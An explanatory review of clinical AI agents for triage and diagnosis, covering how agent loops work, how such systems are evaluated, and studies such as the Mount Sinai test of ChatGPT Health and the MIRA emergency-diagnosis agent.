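# Clinical AI agents for triage, diagnosis, treatment choice and trial matching: what they cover and what they leave out

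## What a clinical agent is and what makes its workflow structured

A clinical agent is a software system in which a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text, works on a medical task in several steps. At each step the system can call a tool, which is a function such as a drug-label lookup, a query to the patient's record or an image classifier, and the result helps determine the next step. Designers usually start from a general LLM, called the base model, and add instructions, tools and limits. They have built agents for most decisions in a patient's care: how urgently the patient needs a doctor, what is wrong, which treatment to give, which drug suits a tumour's mutations, and which clinical trial might accept the patient.

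Medical software that works towards a goal is about fifty years old. In the 1970s, MYCIN gave advice on antibiotics, and INTERNIST-I proposed diagnoses in internal medicine, but people had to write and maintain all the knowledge these programs used by hand. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, trace the development from these programs through single-task image classifiers to present systems, and count 557 studies of medical agents between January 2022 and July 2026. There is no settled definition of a medical agent. Fan and colleagues looked for a working mechanism, such as planning, tool use, memory or revision after feedback, regardless of what a system's makers called it. Ardic (2026) requires planning, tool use and adaptation to intermediate results, treats memory as optional, and regards human oversight as a safeguard around the agent rather than one of its abilities.

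### The agent loop

In the simplest use of a chatbot, someone types a description and the model replies once, using only that description and what it learned in training. If the person forgets to mention a kidney problem, the reply does not account for it.

An agent runs in a loop. The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (2022), a method that alternates written reasoning with actions such as Wikipedia lookups. In a clinical agent, the loop works as follows.

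1. Read the case. The software gives the model the patient's details, the task and a list of the available tools.
2. Choose a tool. The model writes a request that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software then runs the request, since the model cannot open a record by itself.
3. Read the result. The software adds whatever the tool returned to the text in front of the model, so that the next output depends on it.
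4. Decide whether to go on. The model either requests another tool, which leads back to step 2, or moves to an answer. Designers often cap the number of rounds or set points at which the system must stop and ask a person.
5. Answer.

The third step matters most. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes tool results in its guide *Building effective agents* as the "ground truth" against which an agent assesses its progress. A larger task takes more rounds. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, give the example of an agent told to optimise a patient's blood-thinning treatment. It retrieves guidelines, assesses bleeding risk, checks for drug interactions and recommends a monitoring schedule.

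Some systems called clinical agents do not leave the fourth step to the model. Anthropic distinguishes agents, in which the LLM directs its own process, from workflows, which follow a path programmers wrote beforehand. The taxonomy in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) similarly does not count fixed steps or simple branching as planning. By that standard, many published clinical agents are fixed pipelines, including TrialGPT, a well-known trial-matching system. This is not necessarily a fault. Fan and colleagues judge fixed pipelines the easiest design to validate but the least adaptable. They argue that the more freely a system chooses its path, the more evaluators have to examine that path as well as the final output.

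### Four features of a structured workflow

Here, "structured" describes the task, not who controls the steps. An agent can choose the order of its lookups and still work within a structured workflow, provided its designers have settled four things in advance.

The input describes one patient, through a record, a scan or an account of symptoms. The designers choose which sources the system consults, such as a patient record, drug label, guideline or registry. The answer comes from a set that someone could in principle list beforehand, whether small (the five urgency levels of many emergency departments) or very large (every named disease). A clinician can check the result, or it can be compared with a reference answer. Tasks have these features to different degrees, and planning treatment for advanced cancer is much less structured than assigning an urgency level.

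Ruth, an invented patient, is 68 and has just been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor asks an agent whether she can start extended-release metformin, a common first drug for the condition. Metformin is unsafe when the kidneys work poorly. Doctors usually measure kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is roughly how fast the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size. The agent can query Ruth's electronic health record (EHR), which contains her notes, orders and results. It also has an eGFR calculator and a drug-label lookup. The designers allow four answers: start, starting not recommended, contraindicated, or test the kidneys first.

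| Round | Tool call | What the tool returns | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EHR query: latest eGFR | 52, fourteen months old | Looks for a newer blood result |
| 2 | EHR query: creatinine, last three months | 1.5 mg/dL, eight days old, with no eGFR beside it | Converts it to an eGFR |
| 3 | Calculator: creatinine 1.5, age 68, female | eGFR 38 | Looks up the limits for the drug |
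| 4 | Label lookup: metformin and kidney function | Contraindicated below 30; starting not recommended from 30 to 45 | Answers |

The agent answers "starting not recommended" and gives the eGFR, its date and the passage from the label. The limits come from the real label text in NDCList's *Metformin Tablet, Extended Release*. The third round follows real guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, which told manufacturers to base the decision on eGFR instead of creatinine alone, because eGFR also accounts for factors such as age, and to have doctors obtain it before treatment starts. The metformin record on the label server of the FDA (2026) is a structured file with a document code, a title and an effective date, so software can search it without a language model.

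If the agent had stopped after finding the first eGFR, 52, and gone straight to the label, it would have answered "start", because the label's limits don't rule out starting at that value. That answer would have rested on a genuine number from the record and a genuine label. If the old value had been 41, stopping early would have produced the right answer by a bad route, and nobody who graded only final answers would have noticed. Fan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to look at the observable actions and tool outputs, since a correct answer may come from an invalid path.

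Ruth's doctor can check all of this in a few minutes by opening the blood result, repeating the calculation and reading the label. The doctor also still decides whether to prescribe. "Not recommended" is weaker than "contraindicated", and there may be reasons to prescribe anyway. Dinc and Ardic report that many medical agents work within predefined kinds of action and need explicit human approval for actions with serious consequences.

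### Translational evidence synthesis on the same four features

Translational evidence synthesis is the weighing of laboratory, animal, genetic and clinical evidence to judge whether a biological finding could become a useful therapy. For example, if blocking a certain protein slows kidney scarring in mice, researchers would judge whether a drug against that protein would help people like Ruth. This question is broader than that of a conventional systematic review, which pools the clinical studies on one treatment. Even those reviews took an average of five experts and 67.3 weeks, according to an analysis of 195 reviews cited in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*.

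| Feature | Can Ruth start metformin? | Could blocking the protein become a therapy? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One patient's record | A biological claim about a group of patients whose limits are themselves uncertain |
| Sources | A record, a calculator and a label, all chosen beforehand | Cell and mouse experiments, human genetics, early trials; deciding which of them count is part of the work |
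| Answer | One of four | An argued judgement with a degree of confidence, perhaps with a proposal for the next experiment |
| Check | Her doctor, in minutes | Often nobody, until someone runs the experiment or the trial |

Developers already build separate agents for the two kinds of work. *Vibe Medicine* (2026) distinguishes decision-support agents, which combine a patient's notes, images and measurements, from research agents, which work with databases, literature and code. The last row of the table matters even when a research agent cites good sources. According to *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026), archived laboratory or clinical observations count as evidence for an agent's output, but prospective validation requires testing that output directly.

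### What each kind of study can show

Researchers could test the metformin agent in at least four ways, and a score of 90% would mean something different in each.

A benchmark would contain a few hundred questions with known answers, one of them reading "a 68-year-old woman with an eGFR of 38". A high score would show that the model can apply the rule once somebody has picked out the relevant facts, but not that the agent would have found the eight-day-old creatinine result. In *AgentClinic*, a simulated clinic for testing agents, some models' diagnostic accuracy on questions from a medical examination set fell to less than a tenth of its original level when they had to gather the same information step by step. Benchmark questions may also have been in the model's training text, in which case the score partly measures recall.

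In a simulated-patient test, a second program plays Ruth or her hospital and releases information only when the agent asks for it. Researchers can see whether the agent asks for the right things and when it stops asking, but not how it copes with real people, who forget, misdescribe and misread. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study with human participants, compared examination questions and simulated users with real users. Models scored higher on matched examination questions than with real users in 26 of 30 comparisons, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. Models also performed better with simulated users than with real ones, and those results were only weakly correlated.

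A retrospective study tests an agent on past cases, such as five hundred earlier patients whose doctors considered metformin. It uses real, messy records and compares the agent's answers with what clinicians decided or what later turned out to be true. But the records contain only the tests that clinicians ordered, so if the agent asks for a different one, it gets no result and researchers can't tell whether the request was wise. Notes written after the decision can also reveal the answer unless researchers remove them. Records from a second hospital help show whether the agent has merely fitted the habits of the first.

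A prospective study follows new cases as they arrive, before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers often begin in silent mode, where the agent runs on live data but clinicians do not see its answers. This shows how the agent handles missing results and late entries, but not whether it affects care, since nobody acts on its output. Measuring that effect requires clinicians to use the agent and a comparison group to go without it, most reliably in a randomised trial. Even then, the finding is established only for the users, patients and system version in the trial.

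Studies of clinical LLMs use simulated scenarios or examination-style tasks more often than real patient data. A review in *Nature Medicine*, as summarised by France's Institut national du cancer (2026), counted 1,857 studies on simulated scenarios and 1,704 on examination-style tasks, but 1,048 with real patient data, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials. A later review, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found 73 randomised trials of generative AI in medicine, with a median of 100 participants. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found 678 papers on agentic and multi-agent clinical systems and classed only seven as randomised, controlled or prospective.

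### Published scores and old base models

A clinical agent's score also reflects the performance of its base model, which is usually old by the time the paper appears. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the time between the release of the newest model family named in a medical study and the study's publication. The mean rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. The median for randomised trials was 21 months.

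*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 LLM evaluations, many of them clinical. Among the 2026 papers whose newest tested model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor's release. Much of the delay comes before peer review. Among such journal articles from all the years studied, about four in five of those with known submission dates were already behind when they reached the journal. Slow trials do not seem to explain the lag. Trials of model families still under development were no further behind than other kinds of study, though there were only 22 such trials, so this is suggestive at best. However, 62% of randomised trials tested a family that its developer had discontinued.

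The models tested are less capable, as well as older, than the best ones available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) scored the models in thousands of papers on a common capability index and found the median paper about 10 points behind the best model publicly available at the time of testing. That gap is roughly a third larger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. For example, *AgentClinic* was published in a journal in 2026, but the model that did best in most of its settings was Claude 3.5, from 2024. The oncology agent that reviews cite most often runs on GPT-4, a 2023 model.

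A published score measures one system at one date, so a poor score is weak evidence about what the same design could do with a current model. A newer model may not fix every failure, though. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the old tests and leave open how many results would change, and Gabashvili does not treat a successor's release as proof that it does the task better. Good scores do not automatically carry over either, because a hospital that replaces the base model has a different system from the one studied. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version, so readers often cannot tell which system was tested.

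## Triage: deciding how urgently a patient needs care

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department or phone a clinic, and many people now do it themselves by typing their symptoms into a chatbot. The task seems well suited to an agent when a clinician can check the choice, because each case involves one patient and a short list of possible answers. When the software talks to the patient directly, a wrong answer can reach the patient before any clinician has seen it.

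### From symptoms to an urgency level

Suppose Ruth faints in her kitchen one Sunday and phones her clinic, where a triage agent answers. The agent first asks what she was doing, whether she hit her head, and which medicines she takes. It also checks for danger signs, which are findings that call for emergency care regardless of her other answers. After a faint, these include chest pain, a racing heartbeat just beforehand, and fainting during exercise or while lying down, because they suggest a heart problem. If Ruth has none of them, the agent assigns an urgency level from a fixed list, directs her to care, perhaps by booking an appointment for the next day, and files a note.

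At any point, the agent may not have enough information to choose an urgency level. Ruth, for example, lives alone and can't say how long she was unconscious. A carefully designed agent then passes her and her answers so far to a nurse instead of picking the most likely level. Commercial services work in a similar order. *Reimagine Care Pitches a "Travel Desk" for Patients Between Cancer Visits* (Caffrey, 2026) describes a company that pairs AI-supported triage with cancer nurses and divides the work into five steps: capture, understand, prioritise, act and document.

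The designers also have to decide how likely an emergency must be before the agent sends someone to hospital. Under-triage, which means rating a case as less urgent than the reference judgment, can be fatal. Over-triage, which means rating it as more urgent, wastes the patient's evening, may leave them with a large bill, and fills the waiting room, which delays care for others.

Suppose missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless hospital visit. If p is the probability that Ruth has an emergency, sending her in is the better choice when 50 × p is greater than 1 − p, which puts the threshold at 1/51, or about 2%. A clinic that thought a miss only nine times as bad would set the threshold at 10%. The threshold should also depend on the patient. Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, points out that a low-grade fever can signal a life-threatening infection in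 someone on chemotherapy, so a cancer centre should escalate these patients' calls at a lower temperature than a general clinic would.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the agent has to get better at telling the cases apart.

### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi, Hugo and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of error in the health section of OpenAI's chatbot. They tested it from January 9 to 11, days after its launch, and the results drew wide media coverage. ChatGPT Health is a consumer chatbot, not a triage agent with a bounded job. Users can type anything into it, no clinician checks its replies, and it has no set list of urgency levels. OpenAI said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), and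 such statements affect which rules for patient-facing software apply. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that people will use it for triage anyway, and that OpenAI had advertised help with judging how urgently to see a clinician.

The researchers, based at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, which made 60 vignettes (short written cases) in 21 specialties. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood results and vital signs. The researchers then varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as having no insurance. Each detail had two options, which gave 16 combinations per vignette and 960 replies in total.

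Every prompt asked the chatbot for a short explanation, a confidence percentage and one letter, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). It told the chatbot to rely only on the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physician co-authors had independently set the correct level for each vignette from published guidelines, and they agreed closely. They accepted a single level for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline cases.

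The headline results come from the 480 replies to cases with a single correct level.

| Correct level | Replies | Right | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The chatbot did well in the middle of the urgency scale and badly at both ends. The 52% figure for emergencies rated too low is based on 64 replies to only two scenarios. The chatbot underrated a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. When a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient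 to hospital in all 128 replies. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress.

The asthma replies fit that interpretation. The patient's blood gases and weak breathing-test result pointed to approaching respiratory failure. Yet one reply said that because the patient could still speak in full sentences, "it doesn't appear immediately life-threatening", and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

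Measurements reduced over-triage of harmless complaints from 95% of replies to 34%. They didn't help with ketoacidosis, where all five misses came from the version with laboratory results. Several of those replies called the normal-looking values reassuring.

A remark playing down the symptoms had no detectable effect in clear cases, but in borderline cases it raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3% to 13%. Of the 40 shifts with or without the remark, 21 were towards less urgent care, so the remark seems mainly to have made the recommendations less consistent, not less urgent. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, but there were too few under-triaged replies to rule out a sizeable one. The chatbot's stated confidence didn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared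 after the researchers adjusted for case difficulty.

The team also checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed its suicide-crisis notice, which points users to a helpline. In one scenario, the notice appeared in all 16 replies when the prompt contained only symptoms and in none when it also contained test results. A senior author said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The full counts support a weaker claim. Across seven scenarios, the notice appeared in 16 of 96 replies (about 17%) where the person had identified a suicide method and in 25 of 128 (about 20%) where they had not, so it was unreliable at both levels of risk.

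### Objections to the test, and a partial retest

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company keeps updating the model, according to the British doctors' magazine Pulse. The journal's reviewers had made related points before publication. According to the published review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, one reviewer did not think the prompts resembled what a patient would write and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. The reviewer also noted that the 16 variations barely changed the answers, so the researchers had not really tested the system 960 times.

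Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the fixed format because it let them change one detail at a time. They also argued that their error rates are probably a lower bound, since real messages are less complete than their vignettes. That argument is doubtful, because a chatbot in ordinary use can ask patients for missing details, and the prompt discouraged that.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested the objection about format in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They gave 17 scenarios, including asthma and ketoacidosis, to five general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Half of the experiment copied the exam-style instructions. In the other half, the models received messages like those a patient might type, with no instructions on how to answer, and two LLMs sorted the free-text replies into the four levels.

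Overall accuracy rose modestly, from 64% to 70%. For asthma, however, three models given the same clinical content almost always failed when they had to choose a lettered option, but always recommended emergency care when they could answer in their own words.

| Model | Correct with a forced letter | Correct with free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
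| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 each | 25 of 25 each |

For those three models, the letter did not reflect the advice a patient would have received. The effect did not hold consistently under the original wording. On the prompts the Mount Sinai team released, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, even when forced to answer with a letter, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 asthma prompts and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis prompts. Removing the instructions step by step improved some models' results and worsened others'.

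This experiment also did not include ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the researchers' region. According to the Mount Sinai log, the product ran on a small GPT-5 model, whereas Fraile Navarro and colleagues used larger models. Their overall result held when they later added the newer GPT-5.3 Instant, but that is weak evidence about newer versions of ChatGPT Health, which the Mount Sinai team has said it will keep testing.

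The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use. It averages one scenario that went very badly with another that mostly went well, and the test format can itself cause failures. The asthma result is harder to dismiss because both the chatbot's letter answers and its written explanations were reassuring, although it wrote the explanations under the same constraints.

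### The same error rates in 1,000 callers

Error rates alone don't show how many people each kind of error affects. Suppose 1,000 people call a phone line, of whom 30 have an emergency, 400 could safely stay at home and 570 fall in between. At the error rates in the Mount Sinai test, the line would miss about 16 emergencies (52% of 30) and needlessly escalate about 260 calls (65% of 400).

There are far fewer missed emergencies than needless escalations only because emergencies are rare. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless escalation, the 16 misses are as bad as 800 escalations and account for most of the total harm. The 260 over-triaged callers wouldn't all go to hospital, since over-triage here means any advice stronger than staying at home. Many would instead have a doctor's appointment they did not need.

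Different parts of the same study give different numbers.

| Rates taken from | Missed, of 30 emergencies | Needlessly escalated, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| All clear cases | 16 | 260 |
| Cases with measurements | 17 | 138 |
| Cases with symptoms only | 14 | 381 |

Someone phoning from home usually has no blood results, so the last row may be the closest match to a phone line. In that row, the line escalates nearly every non-urgent caller. The number of misses depends even more on the mix of emergencies. The line would miss about 26 of the 30 emergencies if they all resembled the asthma case, but only about 5 if they were spread evenly across the six emergency scenarios, four of which are textbook cases.

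Lowering the threshold so that every "within 24 to 48 hours" becomes "go now" would catch emergencies like the asthma attack, but it would also send to hospital most of the patients who could wait a day or two. ChatGPT Health gave the 24-to-48-hour answer in 77% of the cases where it was correct.

### When the patient has to describe the problem

The Mount Sinai prompts gave the chatbot the relevant facts already in order. A patient has to notice the facts, judge that they matter and type them in. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, measured how much goes wrong in that process.

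The researchers had 1,298 adults in the UK play the patient in scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

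Working alone from the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average and chose the right action 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

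Bean and colleagues read a sample of 30 conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out important facts. The person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but they also made wrong suggestions, and participants often failed to pick out the relevant one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

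These are 2024 models, and current ones would very probably do better with the full scenario. People might not do better with them, because the study traced most of the loss to the conversation and much less to medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues leave this question open. The family physician Kenny Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, concludes that a chatbot has to ask for the facts a patient doesn't know are relevant. Designers can build and test this ability, and the first step of the triage procedure above depends on it.

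There is some more favourable evidence for software made specifically to assess symptoms. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of one such platform. The study looked at the care people intended to seek and the care they sought, and found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of services after they used the platform.

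### Triage software with a narrower job

Hospitals that use AI for triage have mostly given it less to decide. Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina announced in December 2026 that it would extend a voice agent on its nurse phone line to all eight of its locations. The agent, Sage, from Ellipsis Health, collects details from callers and filters out non-clinical requests such as scheduling. Separating scheduling calls from medical ones is easier than ranking medical calls by urgency, and doubtful calls can safely default to a nurse.

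In the pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds, according to *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026). Yesil reports a drop from 75% to 26% and a projected saving of 7,200 staff hours a year.

These are measures of workload. They don't show how many of the 490 calls involved a symptom that a nurse should have heard about at once, or how quickly urgent callers got through. Yesil makes the same point and recommends that hospitals track how accurately calls are escalated and what happens to patients. This tracking matters more on a cancer line than on most, because a caller who wants to move an appointment may mention a slight fever only in passing. Ellipsis Health has announced that Sage will assess symptoms using triage protocols from another company, Clearstep, but the announcement was not specifically about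 Duke.

Measuring how often an agent misses urgent calls can require thousands of calls. If an agent catches all 300 urgent calls in a test, its true miss rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence. If 3% of calls are urgent, collecting those 300 takes about 10,000 calls, and nurses have to review the diverted ones to find any misses. Small live studies can easily include no emergencies. In Google's clinic study of its diagnostic agent AMIE, for example, no patient needed emergency referral.

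In an emergency department, the software can advise a nurse who can see the patient. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues of a decision-support tool for triage nurses. Nurses using the tool were more accurate at identifying patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. These results are closer to the evidence a hospital needs than Duke's call figures, because they cover the quality of decisions as well as speed.

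Most faints (syncope) are harmless, but a few come from heart disease, so the emergency doctor's main task is to find those few. Furlan (2026) reports a system built only for that decision and tested on 266 consecutive patients, median age 73, at three hospitals. Two experienced investigators had judged from the medical reports whether each faint had a cardiovascular cause. The system used LLMs to enlarge its training data, but it makes its predictions with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests. A doctor can follow the branches to see why it rated a patient as high risk.

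The study scored predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing. The system scored 0.57 for identifying the cause of the faint and 0.43 for predicting serious events in the following 30 days. If the two groups of patients were equal in size and the errors evenly split, the system would have classified about 79% and 72% of patients correctly. That is useful as a second opinion but too inaccurate for sending people home without seeing a clinician. The coefficient also combines missed heart problems with false alarms, so a hospital would need separate counts of each before choosing a threshold.

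## Taking a history, ordering tests and reaching a diagnosis

A triage agent can tell Ruth to see a doctor tomorrow without working out why she fainted. Diagnosis is harder for software because there are thousands of possible diseases, and the agent may have to gather the evidence as well as interpret it. Three systems with substantial results from 2026 divide this work differently between software and clinicians. MIRA, a research agent from Dresden and Heidelberg, works through cases in a simulated hospital record. AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, has interviewed real patients in Boston. AI Consult checks clinicians' notes in a chain of Kenyan clinics.

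### From the first question to the final diagnosis

Suppose Ruth goes to an emergency department after her faint. The doctor asks what happened and lists possible explanations, called a differential diagnosis. For Ruth, these might include a drop in blood pressure on standing, a disturbed heart rhythm and anaemia. Blood pressure readings taken lying and standing, a heart tracing and a blood count would help to tell them apart. A normal blood count rules out anaemia, and an abnormal heart tracing makes a heart problem the most likely explanation. The doctor stops testing when another result would not change her care.

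| Step | MIRA | AMIE (clinic study) | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Chats with a simulated patient | Chats with the real patient | Reads the clinician's notes |
| Possible diagnoses | Can ask a separate reasoning model for a plan | Keeps a running list during the chat | Comments on the clinician's diagnosis |
| Tests | Orders examinations, laboratory tests and scans | Cannot order any | Leaves ordering to the clinician |
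| Revision | Reads each result and can order more | Sums up the story and invites corrections | Reads the clinician's new entries |
| End | Submits a diagnosis; the software forces one after 20 turns | The patient ends the chat, and the list goes to the doctor | The clinician decides |

Of the three, only MIRA can order tests. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, gave it eleven tools with more than 85,000 options in total. Over 80,000 of these are codes for operations and other procedures, which MIRA searches by description. It has far fewer options for reaching a diagnosis: 246 laboratory tests, 28 urine tests, 176 microbiology tests, a physical examination, and scans by type and body region. The software blocks any laboratory order outside its list, but MIRA can still order unnecessary tests that are on it.

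MIRA finishes a case by calling an admission tool and stating its diagnosis. It always did this without the software having to force it. In the main experiment, this was the only way to finish a case, so MIRA could not send anyone home.

### MIRA on 574 emergency cases

Ferber and colleagues took their cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 2008 to 2019. MIRA began each case with one line giving the patient's main complaint. A second language model played the patient. It answered from the history in the patient's notes and was told to reply "I don't know" to anything the notes did not cover. When MIRA ordered a test, it received the real patient's result, or a message that none was available.

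All 574 patients had one of eight diseases, and MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of cases. It did best on appendicitis (146 of 148 cases) and pancreatitis (92.3%), and worst on pneumonia (72.4%) and urinary tract infection (77.6%). Appendicitis and gallbladder inflammation made up nearly half of the cases, so the overall figure would be different in a department with a different mix of patients. Another language model decided whether each diagnosis matched, and a physician who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with 96.5% of them.

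Doctors then worked through 311 of the same cases, using the same simulated patient and tools. MIRA was right in 87.8% of them. In the paper, four specialists at one German university hospital, each with 7 to 11 years of practice, scored 78.1%. A separate group of six physicians scored 71.1%. It consisted of four residents (one fresh from the licensing examination), a radiologist, and a specialist in blood diseases and cancer. Ferber and colleagues chose that mixture because junior doctors usually staff German emergency departments. Nature's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), instead credits six physicians with the 78.1% score.

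The doctors on each panel divided the cases among themselves. Each specialist saw about 78 patients, so one unusually good or bad doctor could have shifted the panel's score by several points. The paper's supplement (Kather, 2026) lists the cases that only one side got right.

| Disease | Shared cases | Only MIRA right | Only the specialist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 11 | 4 |
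| Pancreatitis | 42 | 8 | 1 |
| Pneumonia | 26 | 8 | 3 |
| Appendicitis | 43 | 5 | 0 |
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) | 44 | 6 | 3 |
| Cholecystitis (inflamed gallbladder) | 45 | 4 | 2 |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 311 | 48 | 18 |

The difference of 48 against 18 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the numbers for each disease are small, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple comparisons. Press coverage has sometimes overstated the results. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes the two panels correctly but names pancreatic cancer as a disease on which MIRA outperformed doctors, when MIRA tied with the specialists and led the mixed group by one case.

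Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, one of the outside experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), argued that MIRA's lead came mostly from diseases with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis, and was smallest for pneumonia and urinary infection. The paired counts do not support this. Pneumonia and urinary infection contributed 12 cases to MIRA's net lead of 30 over the specialists, the same number as appendicitis and pancreatitis.

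Xing also pointed out that MIRA ordered about twice as many blood tests as the doctors, and that the extra information could explain its better diagnoses. This objection is stronger. MIRA requested 51% of the blood tests in the original records, against 28% for the specialists and 35% for the mixed group. The study's interface may have widened the gap. Hospitals normally let a doctor order a bundle of blood tests together, but Ferber and colleagues removed the bundles to make the task harder. Ticking each test separately is tedious for a doctor but adds little computation for a language model. Even so, MIRA did not order every available test, and it ordered slightly fewer scans than the specialists.

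#### The safety review

One board-certified physician reviewed MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients without knowing whether MIRA or a doctor had produced each set of orders. The physician found no severe drug interactions, no doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys, no conflicts with allergies, no unsafe opioid prescriptions and no risky combinations of drugs that disturb the heart rhythm. Three patients had overlapping orders, such as two blood thinners at once, which the reviewer considered clinically reasonable but thought needed clearer instructions. Of 468 prescriptions, 11 had the wrong dose and 15 the wrong route, for example by mouth instead of into a vein. The reviewer marked a prescription "likely safe" when the record neither contradicted nor confirmed it, so the safety findings partly depend on how complete the records were.

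A separate experiment gave MIRA the option of sending patients home. The team wrote 80 cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, based on 20 real ones, and used standard severity scores to decide who needed admission. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed it and 9 of the 42 who didn't. Six of those 9 had a pulmonary embolism.

#### What the simulation leaves out

Every patient in the main experiment had one of eight diseases, so the study can't show how often MIRA would diagnose appendicitis in someone with a stomach bug. Ferber and colleagues also kept only patients whose emergency department diagnosis agreed with the diagnosis at discharge, so that the first day's results would be enough to reach an answer. This favoured patients whose illness was recognisable early and removed those whose doctors had been wrong at first, the people a diagnostic assistant would help most.

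The simulated patients were also easier to interview than real ones. They gave consistent answers to reworded questions 99.4% of the time, and never revealed the diagnosis early in 933 conversations. Their answers came from a history that a doctor had already organised and written up, whereas real people leave out important facts, as Bean and colleagues found. The doctors in the MIRA study interviewed the same simulated patients, so the comparison with MIRA is fair in this respect, but both might do worse in a real department.

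Ferber and colleagues tested MIRA under less ideal conditions by changing the simulated patient's instructions in six ways, for example by making the patient very anxious or able to speak only German. Accuracy mostly held up, but in the test for sex bias it fell by 10 percentage points across 80 cases (95% interval 2.5 to 17.5). The drop was no longer significant after correction for the six comparisons, and the team describes MIRA's performance as stable. But 80 cases are too few to dismiss a drop of that size without a larger test.

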